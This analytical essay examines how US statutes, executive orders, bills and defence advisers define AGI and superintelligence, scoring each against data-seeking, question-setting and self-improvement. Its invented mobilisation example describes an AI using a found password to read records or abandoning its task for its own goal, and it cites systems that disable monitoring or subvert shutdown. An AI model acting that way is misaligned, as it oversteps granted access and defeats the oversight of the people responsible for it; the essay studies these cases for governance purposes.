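# How national-security policy defines artificial general intelligence: seeking data, setting questions and self-improvement as criteria

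## The three criteria and the vocabulary around them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper on military technology. Governments, armed forces and AI companies now make plans that depend on when such a system arrives and who builds it, but they have no agreed definition of AGI.

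An official with orders to watch for AGI therefore needs to know what would count as seeing it. Public announcements are little help. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test is generally accepted.

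An alternative is to watch for behaviour that would leave traces. Some accounts of AGI assume a machine that finds whatever data it needs, chooses its own questions and improves its own work. The overview *Artificial general intelligence*, from the engineering association IEEE, relays a similar argument that today's systems depend on people to frame the problem, pick the design and assemble the training data. A system without those dependencies would come close to meeting the three criteria. The set is a composite, though, and no known official text requires all three together, so each text needs checking for which of them, if any, it contains.

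### Narrow AI, AGI, superintelligence and agents

Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a limited family of tasks, such as translation or chess. Breadth and skill are separate measures, so a narrow system can be extremely good at what it does. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article for *Scientific American*, Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots), which were barely articulate but general. Musser complains that people have lately conflated breadth with skill, so that "AGI" often means a system that is both general and superhuman.

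Researchers at Google DeepMind built a definition on keeping the two apart. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, drew a grid with two columns, narrow and general, and a ladder of performance running up the side. "Emerging" means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the median of adults who have the relevant skill, "Expert" the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, sits in the superhuman row of the narrow column. ChatGPT, in September 2023, rated only as Emerging AGI, because the rating follows performance on *most* cognitive tasks and a talent for short essays could not lift the rest. (That placement is three years old and is no verdict on current systems.)

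The other widely quoted definition is from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues put that threshold at their Exceptional level, whereas the older idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do fits their Competent level. Two officials can therefore both say "AGI" and mean systems two levels apart. METR, which evaluates AI models, uses the term in its overview *AGI* for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on difficult projects that last months.

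OpenAI has used more than one definition of AGI. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a page online in 2024, defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or economic value. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the company had published new principles that put less weight on AGI than the Charter did.

Superintelligence is a system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (The term is unrelated to "Super Intelligence", capitalised, which has been the US executive branch's official name for all AI since 29 September 2026.) Authors differ on how much more capable it must be. For Morris and colleagues, a superintelligence outperforms every individual human over a wide range of tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, requires a system that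 reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Its definition of AGI requires only that a system reach the human median on most cognitive tasks. The gap between AGI and superintelligence is therefore much larger in the later paper, and a forecast of the time needed to cross it means little unless the forecaster states which pair of definitions they are using.

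An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary language-model systems by their ability to accomplish underspecified objectives, act autonomously and make long-term plans. An agent in this sense may be quite limited, with a goal such as minimising downtime for a server. Cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the document together, and CISA (2026), one of the American co-authors, announced it on 1 May.

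### Why DeepMind's researchers keep autonomy out of the definition

The Charter and *Levels of AGI* differ over the words "highly autonomous". *Levels of AGI* holds that a definition should concern what a system could do, even if no one has deployed it, because requiring deployment would bring in legal, social and ethical hurdles unrelated to the system's abilities. It puts autonomy on a separate scale, on which the AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally an agent. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels, but people still choose which level to use. The paper gives the example of a fully self-driving car whose owner switches off all the automation to teach a teenager to drive.

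This matters to anyone assessing a threat. Suppose a laboratory builds a machine that beats people at most work, but lets it act only when a person asks. Under the Charter's wording, the laboratory could plausibly deny having AGI. Under DeepMind's, the laboratory has AGI and is restricting when it can act, and it could lift that restriction without any further research.

The Charter's wording still has some merit. A machine that needs a person at every step will not replace that person, and to work unattended, a system must be able to plan, notice its own errors and recognise when a task is beyond its abilities. Morris and colleagues partly concede this, suggesting that the higher levels on their autonomy scale may work well only for systems with strong "metacognitive" abilities, such as knowing when to ask for help. Measurement further blurs the distinction between autonomy and capability.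 According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

### Degrees of each criterion

Each of the three criteria is a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that autonomy should be graded, because otherwise regulators would apply the same standard to software that runs a fixed workflow and software that acts independently. The same reasoning applies to data-seeking, question-setting and self-improvement, because the weakest version of each is already ordinary and the strongest would be alarming.

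Data-seeking means deciding what information is missing and acting to obtain it. In the mildest form, a system searches an archive that someone has supplied and notices the gaps. A system with more freedom chooses among several permitted sources, as an agent with web search does. In the strongest form, a system gains access it did not have before, by requesting it, buying it or breaking in. The nearest requirement in *Levels of AGI* is that a general system should know when to ask for help, which involves recognising a gap but leaves a person to fill it.

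Question-setting means choosing what to investigate. Splitting an assigned task into sub-questions is ordinary planning, and some agents already create sub-agents to handle the parts. Proposing a research question goes further, though a person still chooses among the proposals. Choosing final goals differs from both because no person decides the purpose of the system's work.

Technical definitions lend little support to that last degree. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) defines its highest level as a system that evolves without any human intervention, but the system still works towards a *given* goal, "possibly vague and high-level". Genewein and colleagues describe the theoretical limit of machine intelligence as AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, and the reward it maximises comes from its environment. Even at that limit, then, intelligence does not require a system to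 choose its own goals. However, a vague goal can leave a system a great deal to decide. A system told only to keep the country safe would have to choose almost all of its more specific goals itself.

Self-improvement ranges from revising a draft, at its weakest, to building a more capable successor, at its strongest. In between, a system may change its own tools or its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. AI R&D automation is AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Recursive self-improvement, an idea usually traced to a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, is the special case in which each improvement makes the next one easier or faster. A laboratory could automate much of its research without recursive self-improvement if it got a one-off gain that did not compound.

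Researchers have not settled how self-improvement relates to AGI. Two 2025 preprints both grade systems from level 0 to level 4, but they place self-improvement at different levels. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* puts "Self-Improving AI" at level 2 and full AGI at level 4. To reach level 2, a system must show a positive rate of capability gain per unit of resource for seven consecutive days in at least one domain, with changes that an auditor can inspect, and it must also keep itself running. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* puts sustained autonomous self-improvement across diverse sets of tests at level 4 and treats it as the mark of AGI.

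### Capability, authority and access

Definitions often conflate a system's capability (what it can do), its authority (what it is allowed to do) and its access (what it can reach).

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at ExxonMobil, address the first pair in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They base their approach on the workplace, where an employee may be able to do a job alone but still need a signature first. They rate an agent's technical ability on one five-step scale and its permitted autonomy on another. The agent's ability determines the most autonomy it can have. How far below that limit it operates depends on the possible damage, whether anyone can undo the action, and who answers for mistakes. Changes to a code repository can be rolled back, for example, unlike commands sent to a chemical process. They expect most real applications to stay on the lower three steps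 of the autonomy scale, where people execute, instruct or supervise.

Authority can shift between a user and an AI agent even when the agent itself does not change. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical example in which the model, its tools, its computer and the user's request stay the same. Only the user's role varies, from an operator who manages each action to an observer who can do little beyond triggering an emergency stop.

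Access depends on credentials, networks and tools, not on the system's intelligence. The cyber agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needed only one person's, because somebody set the permissions too broadly. The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, which organisations can do only because they control what an agent can reach.

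"Unbounded data access" describes a system's surroundings and permissions. Connecting a simple keyword search to every database in a ministry would not make it more intelligent, nor would disconnecting the most capable model from the network make it less so. If anything, theory associates intelligence with needing less data. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the limit of data efficiency, meaning the most any agent could learn from what it has observed, and stress that even a superintelligence would not be omniscient. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have.

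The boundary blurs in testing. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend evaluating a system together with its built-in tools, and they admit that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it. For example, the AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. A claim about capability should therefore come with a description of the set-up. But the adapter gave Astra access only to its own earlier work, so a better score of this kind is not evidence of wider access to the world.

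### An example: is the army about to mobilise?

In this invented case, an analyst asks an AI system whether a particular country is preparing to mobilise its army. The rows below are alternatives, not stages that a system must pass through in order.

| Degree | What the system does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data-seeking: supplied archive | Searches a folder of reports and notes that none covers reservists after May | What goes into the folder, and whether to fill the gap |
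| Data-seeking: permitted sources | Chooses rail data over newspapers and satellite images, because troop trains displace freight | Which sources are on the list |
| Data-seeking: new access | Identifies hospital blood stocks as the missing evidence and obtains the records | Whether to grant access, if the system asks; nothing in advance, if it does not |
| Question-setting: sub-questions | Asks separately about call-up papers, fuel deliveries and cancelled leave | The main question, and whether the split makes sense |
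| Question-setting: research questions | Suggests asking whether the country could sustain a mobilised army through the winter | Whether to pursue the suggestion |
| Question-setting: final goals | Abandons the assignment and adopts an aim of its own, such as preventing the mobilisation | Nothing about the purpose; they can only try to stop or contain the system |
| Self-improvement: revising a draft | Finds that it counted one exercise twice and corrects the assessment | Whether the assessment goes to ministers |
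| Self-improvement: tools or weights | Writes a better program for counting trains, or retrains itself on past mobilisations | Whether the changed version goes into service, and after what tests |
| Self-improvement: successor | Designs and trains a new model that is better at research and forecasting | The computing budget and the release, provided they have kept control of both |

The hospital records example shows why authority needs to be assessed separately. The system might ask the data's owner for access and wait, or it might find a password in a shared folder and use it. Its inference that blood stocks matter is equally good in both cases, and it reads the same records. The difference is whether someone entitled to approve the access did so. An outside observer who learns only that an AI system read foreign hospital data cannot tell whether it was acting on a signed order or had departed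 from its instructions, and the two call for different responses.

Final goals mark a sharper break than the other rows. At the highest level of Zheng and colleagues' scale of permitted autonomy, which they label "mind off", people no longer supervise the system while it operates, but they have still written its policies and boundaries beforehand. A system that replaces "assess the mobilisation" with "prevent the mobilisation" exceeds every level of permission on the scale.

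A specialised warning system could fit several of the stronger rows and still be narrow AI. It might request new sources, propose questions about armies and retrain itself on old crises, yet be useless at tax law or chemistry. A system that matched the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks would be Competent AGI on DeepMind's grid, even if its owners supplied all its data and gave it one question at a time. It would have to be able to learn new skills, which is the grid's only requirement related to self-improvement. But it would not have to choose its own goals, build a successor or obtain data it hadn't been given, so an official watching only for those behaviours would miss it.

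## Definitions in United States law and executive orders

The law that orders the Pentagon to prepare for AGI does not define it. Other American texts define AI, AGI or superintelligence, but most of these definitions are in bills that Congress has not passed, and their drafters use the same terms for quite different systems. Two proposals mention self-improvement, and no text includes data-seeking in its definition.

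### Human-defined objectives

Congress's general definition of AI, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), is broad. It covers machine-based systems that can, "for a given set of human-defined objectives", predict, recommend or decide things that affect real or virtual environments (law firm Wiley, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). A spam filter qualifies because it decides which messages to hide, and a person gave it the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox.

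The definition does not require self-improvement or data-seeking. It mentions inputs from machines and people, which systems use for perception, according to the paraphrase in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. But a system can meet the definition regardless of who chose the inputs.

Question-setting is harder to fit within the statute, which refers to objectives that people define. The hypothetical system that assesses a mobilisation is still working towards the analyst's objective when it splits the question up, or when it proposes a new one and waits for approval. If it instead sets about preventing the mobilisation, it is pursuing an objective that no person defined, so on a literal reading it no longer counts as AI. The statute would then exclude the system that officials would most want it to cover, while still covering spam filters.

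A better reading relies on the word "can". The definition describes an ability to produce predictions or decisions when given objectives by people. A system that has departed from its assigned task still has that ability, and could presumably still answer another analyst's question. On this reading, the statute excludes only a machine that could never work to a human objective. A court would probably prefer this reading, since courts try to avoid interpretations that lead to absurd results. Still, the reference to human objectives shows that the drafters had tools in mind. The statute does not require a system to set its own final goals, or provide for one that does.

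Defence law has its own definition of AI. Section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 gives five alternative descriptions, one of which covers systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learn from experience and improve with exposure to data. The section does not specify who defines a system's objectives, so a system pursuing its own goals fairly clearly counts as AI. The clause about learning describes a very weak form of self-improvement, which almost any machine-learning model would satisfy, and a system can qualify under one of the other descriptions without it.

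### The AGI that the Pentagon must prepare for

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Its annual report described AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. Under that wording, a machine that outperformed every living physicist and strategist but wrote worse poems than the best poet would not be AGI. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind would classify a system that met the commission's definition as superintelligence.

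The next definition came from the Senate and was much easier to meet. *S. 2604* (Rounds, 2025), a bill introduced on 31 July 2025, proposed a Pentagon steering committee on AGI. It defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", and contrasted them with narrow AI. The definition includes none of the three criteria. "Potential" is its loosest word. A system might have the potential because it already has the ability and nobody has tested it, or because another round of training would supply the ability. An enthusiast could make the second claim about almost any large model. The bill also doesn't specify whether "human intelligence" means the median adult's or an expert's.

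Congress then enacted a similar version of this bill that does not define "artificial general intelligence". The text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The committee's name changed from the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" to the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". The section treats AGI as one item within a wider subject and uses the definition of "artificial intelligence" in section 238(g).

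The boundary of the wider subject is also unclear. The committee must write policy for systems "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems", including those that "approach or achieve" AGI. If "existing" means existing in December 2025, this duty covers the strongest models of 2026. If it means existing at any given time, the duty covers only systems that nobody has built yet, though completed systems would still fall under other duties in the section, which cover "advanced or general purpose" AI of any date. "Approach" is even less clear, because AGI is undefined and nobody can measure how close a system is to it.

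Readers have had to supply their own definition. When DefenseScoop (2025) reported on the committee shortly before the act became law, it used IBM's description of AGI as able to match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task". Rounds had written "most". A system that equals people at nearly everything but keeps failing at a few tasks would therefore meet Rounds's wording but not IBM's. AI has tended to develop in roughly this way.

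Leaving the term undefined has some merit, because a definition fixed in 2025 might have aged badly, and a committee of senior officers can study a subject without first defining its exact limits. But the committee's report will have to adopt some definition, if only implicitly, and Congress has given itself no way to tell whether the Pentagon has chosen one that suits its own interests.

### The committee's duties and its public record

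The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. Its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the officials in charge of acquisition, research, intelligence and AI. The committee must write the policy on future systems and forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI. The technologies listed in the law include agentic algorithms, "world models" (which simulate an environment), chips modelled on the brain, and the infrastructure to run AI at scale. The committee must also assess how adversaries might use AI, including any pursuit of AGI, and develop ways to defend against such use.

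Two of the duties concern human control. The committee must determine how AI would affect commanders in the field. Its strategy for adopting AI must also include guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" as far as practical, and an assessment of people's ability to override the system. Rounds' bill had provided for ethical and policy guardrails but did not mention overrides. Congress therefore dropped the definition of AGI but paid more attention to how much authority a system has.

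The deputy secretary must report the findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The section expires at the end of 2027.

No public report shows that the committee exists or has met. The law set 1 April 2026 as the deadline for creating it and requires a meeting at least every three months, so it should have met at least twice by October. The lack of reports is weak evidence of a missed deadline, since the law does not require the committee to announce its meetings. Announcements also seem unlikely given recent practice at the Pentagon's AI office, whose head sits on the committee. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that by late November the office's website named only two officials, and that spokespeople would not confirm who ran its best-known programme.

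Harrigan (2026), a member of the House, has proposed putting a definition back. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would change the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 to create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Pentagon. It defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts "across a wide variety of domains", including chemical, biological and nuclear applications, cyber offence, persuasion, research and development, "model autonomy" and "self-improvement".

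The amendment comes closer to the three criteria than any other text defining AGI, but it still falls well short of them. It does not mention data-seeking. Autonomy and research overlap with question-setting, since a good researcher chooses what to investigate, but the amendment does not require a system to choose for itself. Even self-improvement may be optional, because American drafters usually put "including" before a list of examples, and a system could reach expert level in a wide variety of domains without being able to improve itself. The comparison with human experts also fits self-improvement poorly, because no human is an expert in rewriting their own brain. Self-improvement here most likely means doing AI research as well as a professional AI researcher. A more detailed passage of the amendment supports this reading by referring to research that produces "increasingly powerful"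 AI.

That passage would also require the Pentagon to maintain its own definitions for tiers of AGI, which would inform intelligence collection and procurement. Tiers make sense here because they let an intelligence officer report a rival's model that has become expert at hacking but not at AI research, whereas an officer ordered to report "AGI" must wait for a single event and may miss it. The amendment, offered in June 2026, is only a proposal, however, and the duty in section 1535 still comes without a definition of AGI.

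### Bills on superintelligence

A definition in a planning law determines what officials study, while a definition in a bill that bans or licenses a technology determines who breaks the law. Two bills of the second kind define superintelligence rather than AGI.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test advanced systems before developers deploy them. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that meets all three of its criteria or could easily be modified to meet them. The system must operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings while pursuing broad objectives. It must also match or exceed people in most domains and have the potential to modify or enhance its own functions independently, in ways that could plausibly defeat human control or oversight.

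That last part makes self-modification a condition, which no other text here does. But the drafters were worried about control and did not mention speed, so recursive self-improvement is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the definition. A system that changed itself once to disable its monitoring would meet it, even if it became no better at making further changes, while a system that redesigned itself every week, faster each time, but only with its engineers' approval, might not. The part on broad objectives comes close to requiring that a system set its own questions, although people may still supply the objective.

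A year later, members of Congress proposed a ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises two bills (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) that would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. A system would count as superintelligence if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

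The breadth test is low for a ban on superintelligence. A system that matched people on most cognitive tasks would be AGI under Rounds' bill, and it would almost certainly cover "a broad range" as well. The ban would therefore stop companies from building the kind of machine that section 1535 tells the Pentagon to prepare to adopt. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* instead describes the test as *surpassing* human abilities across most fields, which would start the ban somewhere above AGI rather than at systems that match people.

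None of the three criteria appears in these tests, although the ban could cover self-improvement indirectly. According to The Standard, it would also restrict systems that could help to create superintelligence. A model that could design better models could fall under that restriction even if it did everything else badly. The sponsors' summary also lists dangerous capabilities that a new federal agency would ensure are removed from AI systems, such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. These capabilities concern what a system does without permission, which the breadth test does not cover.

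Separately from the ban, the bills would pause the development of advanced AI until the agency is running. In the House version, the pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the agency's head would adjust every year. Training compute is a poor proxy for capability, but a developer can calculate it before training begins. Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) that the proposal came amid calls from industry and government for a pause on the most advanced development. Neither bill has become law.

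### A cyber threshold instead of a definition

The executive branch already has a test for dangerous systems that does not involve AGI. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns models with "advanced cyber capabilities". It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and decide how skilled a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting other officials.

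The order places few obligations on developers. They can volunteer a model for assessment and give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly says that it must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

As a trigger, this has an advantage over every definition of AGI described so far because somebody can run the test. The result does not depend on whether the model writes good poetry, sets its own questions or designed its successor. However, the test would not cover a model that transformed AI research or military planning if that model was mediocre at breaking into computers. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders also cannot judge whether the agency has set a sensible threshold.

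Elsewhere, the order addresses data-seeking as a crime. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to gain illegal access to computers, including people who employ agents to take data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. This assumes that a person behind the agent wanted the data. If an agent decided by itself that it needed a file and broke in to get it, prosecutors would have no obvious defendant under the order.

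### "Super Intelligence" as the official name for AI

On 29 September 2026, six days after Bernie Sanders introduced his Senate bill to ban superintelligence, Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), applies to official correspondence, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, justifies the name by citing the technology's "rapidly advancing capabilities". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump explained the change that morning by saying "it's not artificial".

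The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever falls under "artificial intelligence" in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), so the new term has the same scope as the old one and includes ordinary software such as spam filters. Wiley's lawyers also read the order as a change of terms that leaves the scope of federal law the same until Congress amends it.

The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence and assess whether it should modify or replace the existing definition of AI. News coverage up to the deadline of 28 November shows no sign of a proposal, but Kratsios may have submitted one privately, since the order does not say whether he must publish it, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out. The law firm adds that only Congress can change the statute, and that a broader or narrower definition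 would change which products fall under every law that relies on the present one. On the day of the deadline, Trump claimed that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* reports that he did not explain for whom, or how.

Kratsios has to write a definition that reflects the capabilities described in the order's opening section, such as amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking "new forms of creativity". Those are effects on people, and the same program might have them on one user but not another. A definition based literally on them would be harder to test than any of the AGI definitions, and would still not cover data-seeking, question-setting or self-improvement.

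The Pentagon adopted the vocabulary in November. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) carries the announcement, in which the office's head, Cameron Stanley, promises to harness "the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence". (The "Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) Existing programmes continue under the new name, including the Maven Smart System, a platform for command and for combining intelligence. Vincent observes that the new term marks no technological milestone. A foreign analyst who took it in its technical sense would wrongly conclude that the United States had machines far beyond human ability. Anyone comparing American documents from before and after September 2026 has to read "Super Intelligence" as "AI" before drawing conclusions about capability.

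The same caution applies to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Despite its name, the force deals with AI in general. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the force has 120 days to describe the risks and opportunities of AI. It will also review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements under existing authorities.

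If the 120 days run from the announcement, that report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the steering committee's. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, helps to lead the force, and section 1535 gives the holder of his post a seat on the committee. Within two days, Washington may receive one document about "Super Intelligence", meaning all AI, and another about AGI, as its writers define it.

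### The texts scored against the three criteria

The table covers only what each text requires of a system, or lists as a mark of one.

| Text | What it defines | Data-seeking | Question-setting | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | AI: predicts, recommends or decides | No | No; assumes human-defined objectives | No |
| Section 238(g), 2019 defence act | AI: any of five descriptions | No | No | Optional; learning from data is enough |
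| US-China commission, 2024 | AGI: beats the best people at every task | No | No | No |
| S. 2604, 2025 | AGI: potential to match people on most cognitive tasks | No | No | No |
| Section 1535, 2025 | AGI: undefined | No test | No test | No test |
| Harrigan's amendment, 2026 | AGI: expert level in a wide variety of domains | No | Partly, through autonomy and research | Listed among the domains |
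| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Superintelligence: autonomous, human-level or better, self-modifying | No | Partly, through broad objectives | Yes, if it could defeat human control |
| S. 5493 / H.R. 10538, 2026 | Superintelligence: broad human-level ability, or power to disempower humanity | No | No | Not in the definition; a separate restriction covers systems that help to create superintelligence |
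| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Covered frontier model: classified cyber threshold | No | No | No |
| Executive Order 14434, 2026 | Super Intelligence: same scope as 9401(3) | No | No; assumes human-defined objectives | No |

Even where the answer is "no", a qualifying system may still be able to find missing data, frame a research question and design a better AI model, because these are all tasks. The American texts mostly do not require a system to do them unprompted.

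### Is generality too vague for a legal definition?

Lawyers have good reason to dislike phrases such as "most cognitive tasks", because the US Constitution requires criminal laws to be clear enough that ordinary people can work out what they forbid and officials can't enforce them arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The clause required judges to imagine a typical version of each crime, estimate its risk, and decide how much risk was too much.

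A developer would face a similar problem under a ban on systems that match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It would have to guess which domains count, how many make a broad range, and whether the comparison is with an average adult or a specialist. It would also have to decide whether a system that fails the test today could "easily" be modified to pass. The penalties in the Sanders and Casar proposal run to 20 years in prison. The Standard reports that certain provisions require recklessness, which helps somewhat because prosecutors would have to show that a person knew of a risk and disregarded it. But the person would still need to know what outcome they were risking.

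Law can name specific capabilities instead of generality, as Executive Order 14409 does with hacking and Harrigan's amendment does with a longer list. Regulators can then measure each capability separately, although a named capability can be as vague as generality. "Advanced cyber capabilities" is imprecise, and the order makes it workable by assigning an agency to build a benchmark and choose a threshold. The ban's other test, the ability to disempower humanity, names a very specific outcome, but nobody can safely test for it directly. Regulators would have to infer the ability from lesser skills such as hacking and persuasion.

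The same approach could define generality precisely. Congress could direct an agency to publish a set of cognitive tasks, a human comparison group and a pass mark, and to revise them every year. Developers would train their models to the published tasks, and the list would quickly become outdated, but a cyber benchmark has both problems too. The present definitions of AGI are unusable in court mostly because nobody has attached a test to them.

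How precise a legal text needs to be depends on its consequences. No one can be imprisoned under section 1535, and its broad subject suits a committee that must consider the whole work of a military headquarters. A list of dangerous skills would be a poor guide for that committee, since a system could stay below every threshold on the list and still take over most of the staff's work. If Congress wants a criminal ban, however, named capabilities with published tests are a much safer basis than "a broad range of domains or tasks".

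## Definitions by American defence advisers and military writers

To work out how their own side should prepare, defence advisers and officers have to describe what an artificial general intelligence would do in a war, which statutes rarely do. Their conclusions often depend on which abilities they include in their definition.

### AGI as a substitute for people

The term "artificial general intelligence" comes from this literature. Gubrud's 1997 definition, which METR quotes in full, describes AGI as rivalling or surpassing the human brain "in complexity and speed", able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The word "acquire" comes closest to requiring that a system seek data, but a system that learned everything from a library that people had chosen would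 satisfy it. Gubrud's test was whether the machine could replace a person, and he did not require it to choose its own questions or improve itself.

Gubrud (1997) thought AI's ability to replace people mattered because of weapons production. His paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, is mostly about assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. He supposed that a generation of assemblers might take as little as fifteen minutes to copy itself. A country that started *d* minutes after an equally advanced rival would then be behind by a factor of 2^(*d*/15), at least until the leader ran short of materials. An hour's delay would put it at a sixteen-to-one disadvantage, and Gubrud thought that even a few-to-one imbalance might be enough for a successful first strike. AI equivalent to a human would let the whole process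 run without people. Rivals would therefore feel pressure to start building first and, once their forces were close together at sea and in space, to shoot first.

Gubrud's arms race doesn't need recursive self-improvement, because the factories are what multiply, and the AI running them could stay at the same level throughout. It does need assemblers for output to double anywhere near every quarter of an hour, and nobody has built one. Gubrud extended his warning to any military production that AI had fully automated, but an automated shipyard would still be limited by its steel supply, so its output would not grow that fast.

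He also doubted that any country would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. He called the assumption of a one-sided advantage a common fallacy among people who fantasise about future weapons, and expected several powers to acquire the technology at about the same time. He thought each side's fear that the other might get such a lead would drive the race. His eventual remedy was an integrated international security system.

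### JASON and the two meanings of autonomy

Twenty years later, the Pentagon's research office asked JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, whether AGI was getting closer. The office wanted machines that could work outside the orderly settings to which robots were then confined. It described general intelligence as acquiring and representing knowledge, reasoning, and communicating with other agents. It first asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs machines needed to acquire knowledge, including "access to varied sources of information".

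That is a mild form of data-seeking, since the office did not specify who would choose the sources. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) answers "generally speaking, no", because progress was still confined to one domain at a time.

The panel's own definition says that AGI research seeks machines that can sustain long-term goals and intent "or, more generally", perform any intellectual task that a person can. A footnote cites Wikipedia for the second criterion. A machine could meet that criterion without meeting the first if it did every intellectual task that people assigned to it but never formed an intention of its own.

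JASON relied on the first half when it discussed weapons. It listed the X-47B, an unmanned aircraft that can take off from a carrier and refuel in the air; the submarine-tracking ship Sea Hunter; and a South Korean sentry robot that can demand a password and shoot anyone who gets it wrong. The panel considered none of these even a small step towards the autonomy of AGI, which it described as "the ability to set independent goals or intent". It thought the Pentagon was using "autonomy" to mean both freedom of will and the ability to follow a possibly complicated set of rules in response to sensors. The second meaning is closer to "automatic", and JASON worried that the phrase "autonomous weapons" would confuse the public.

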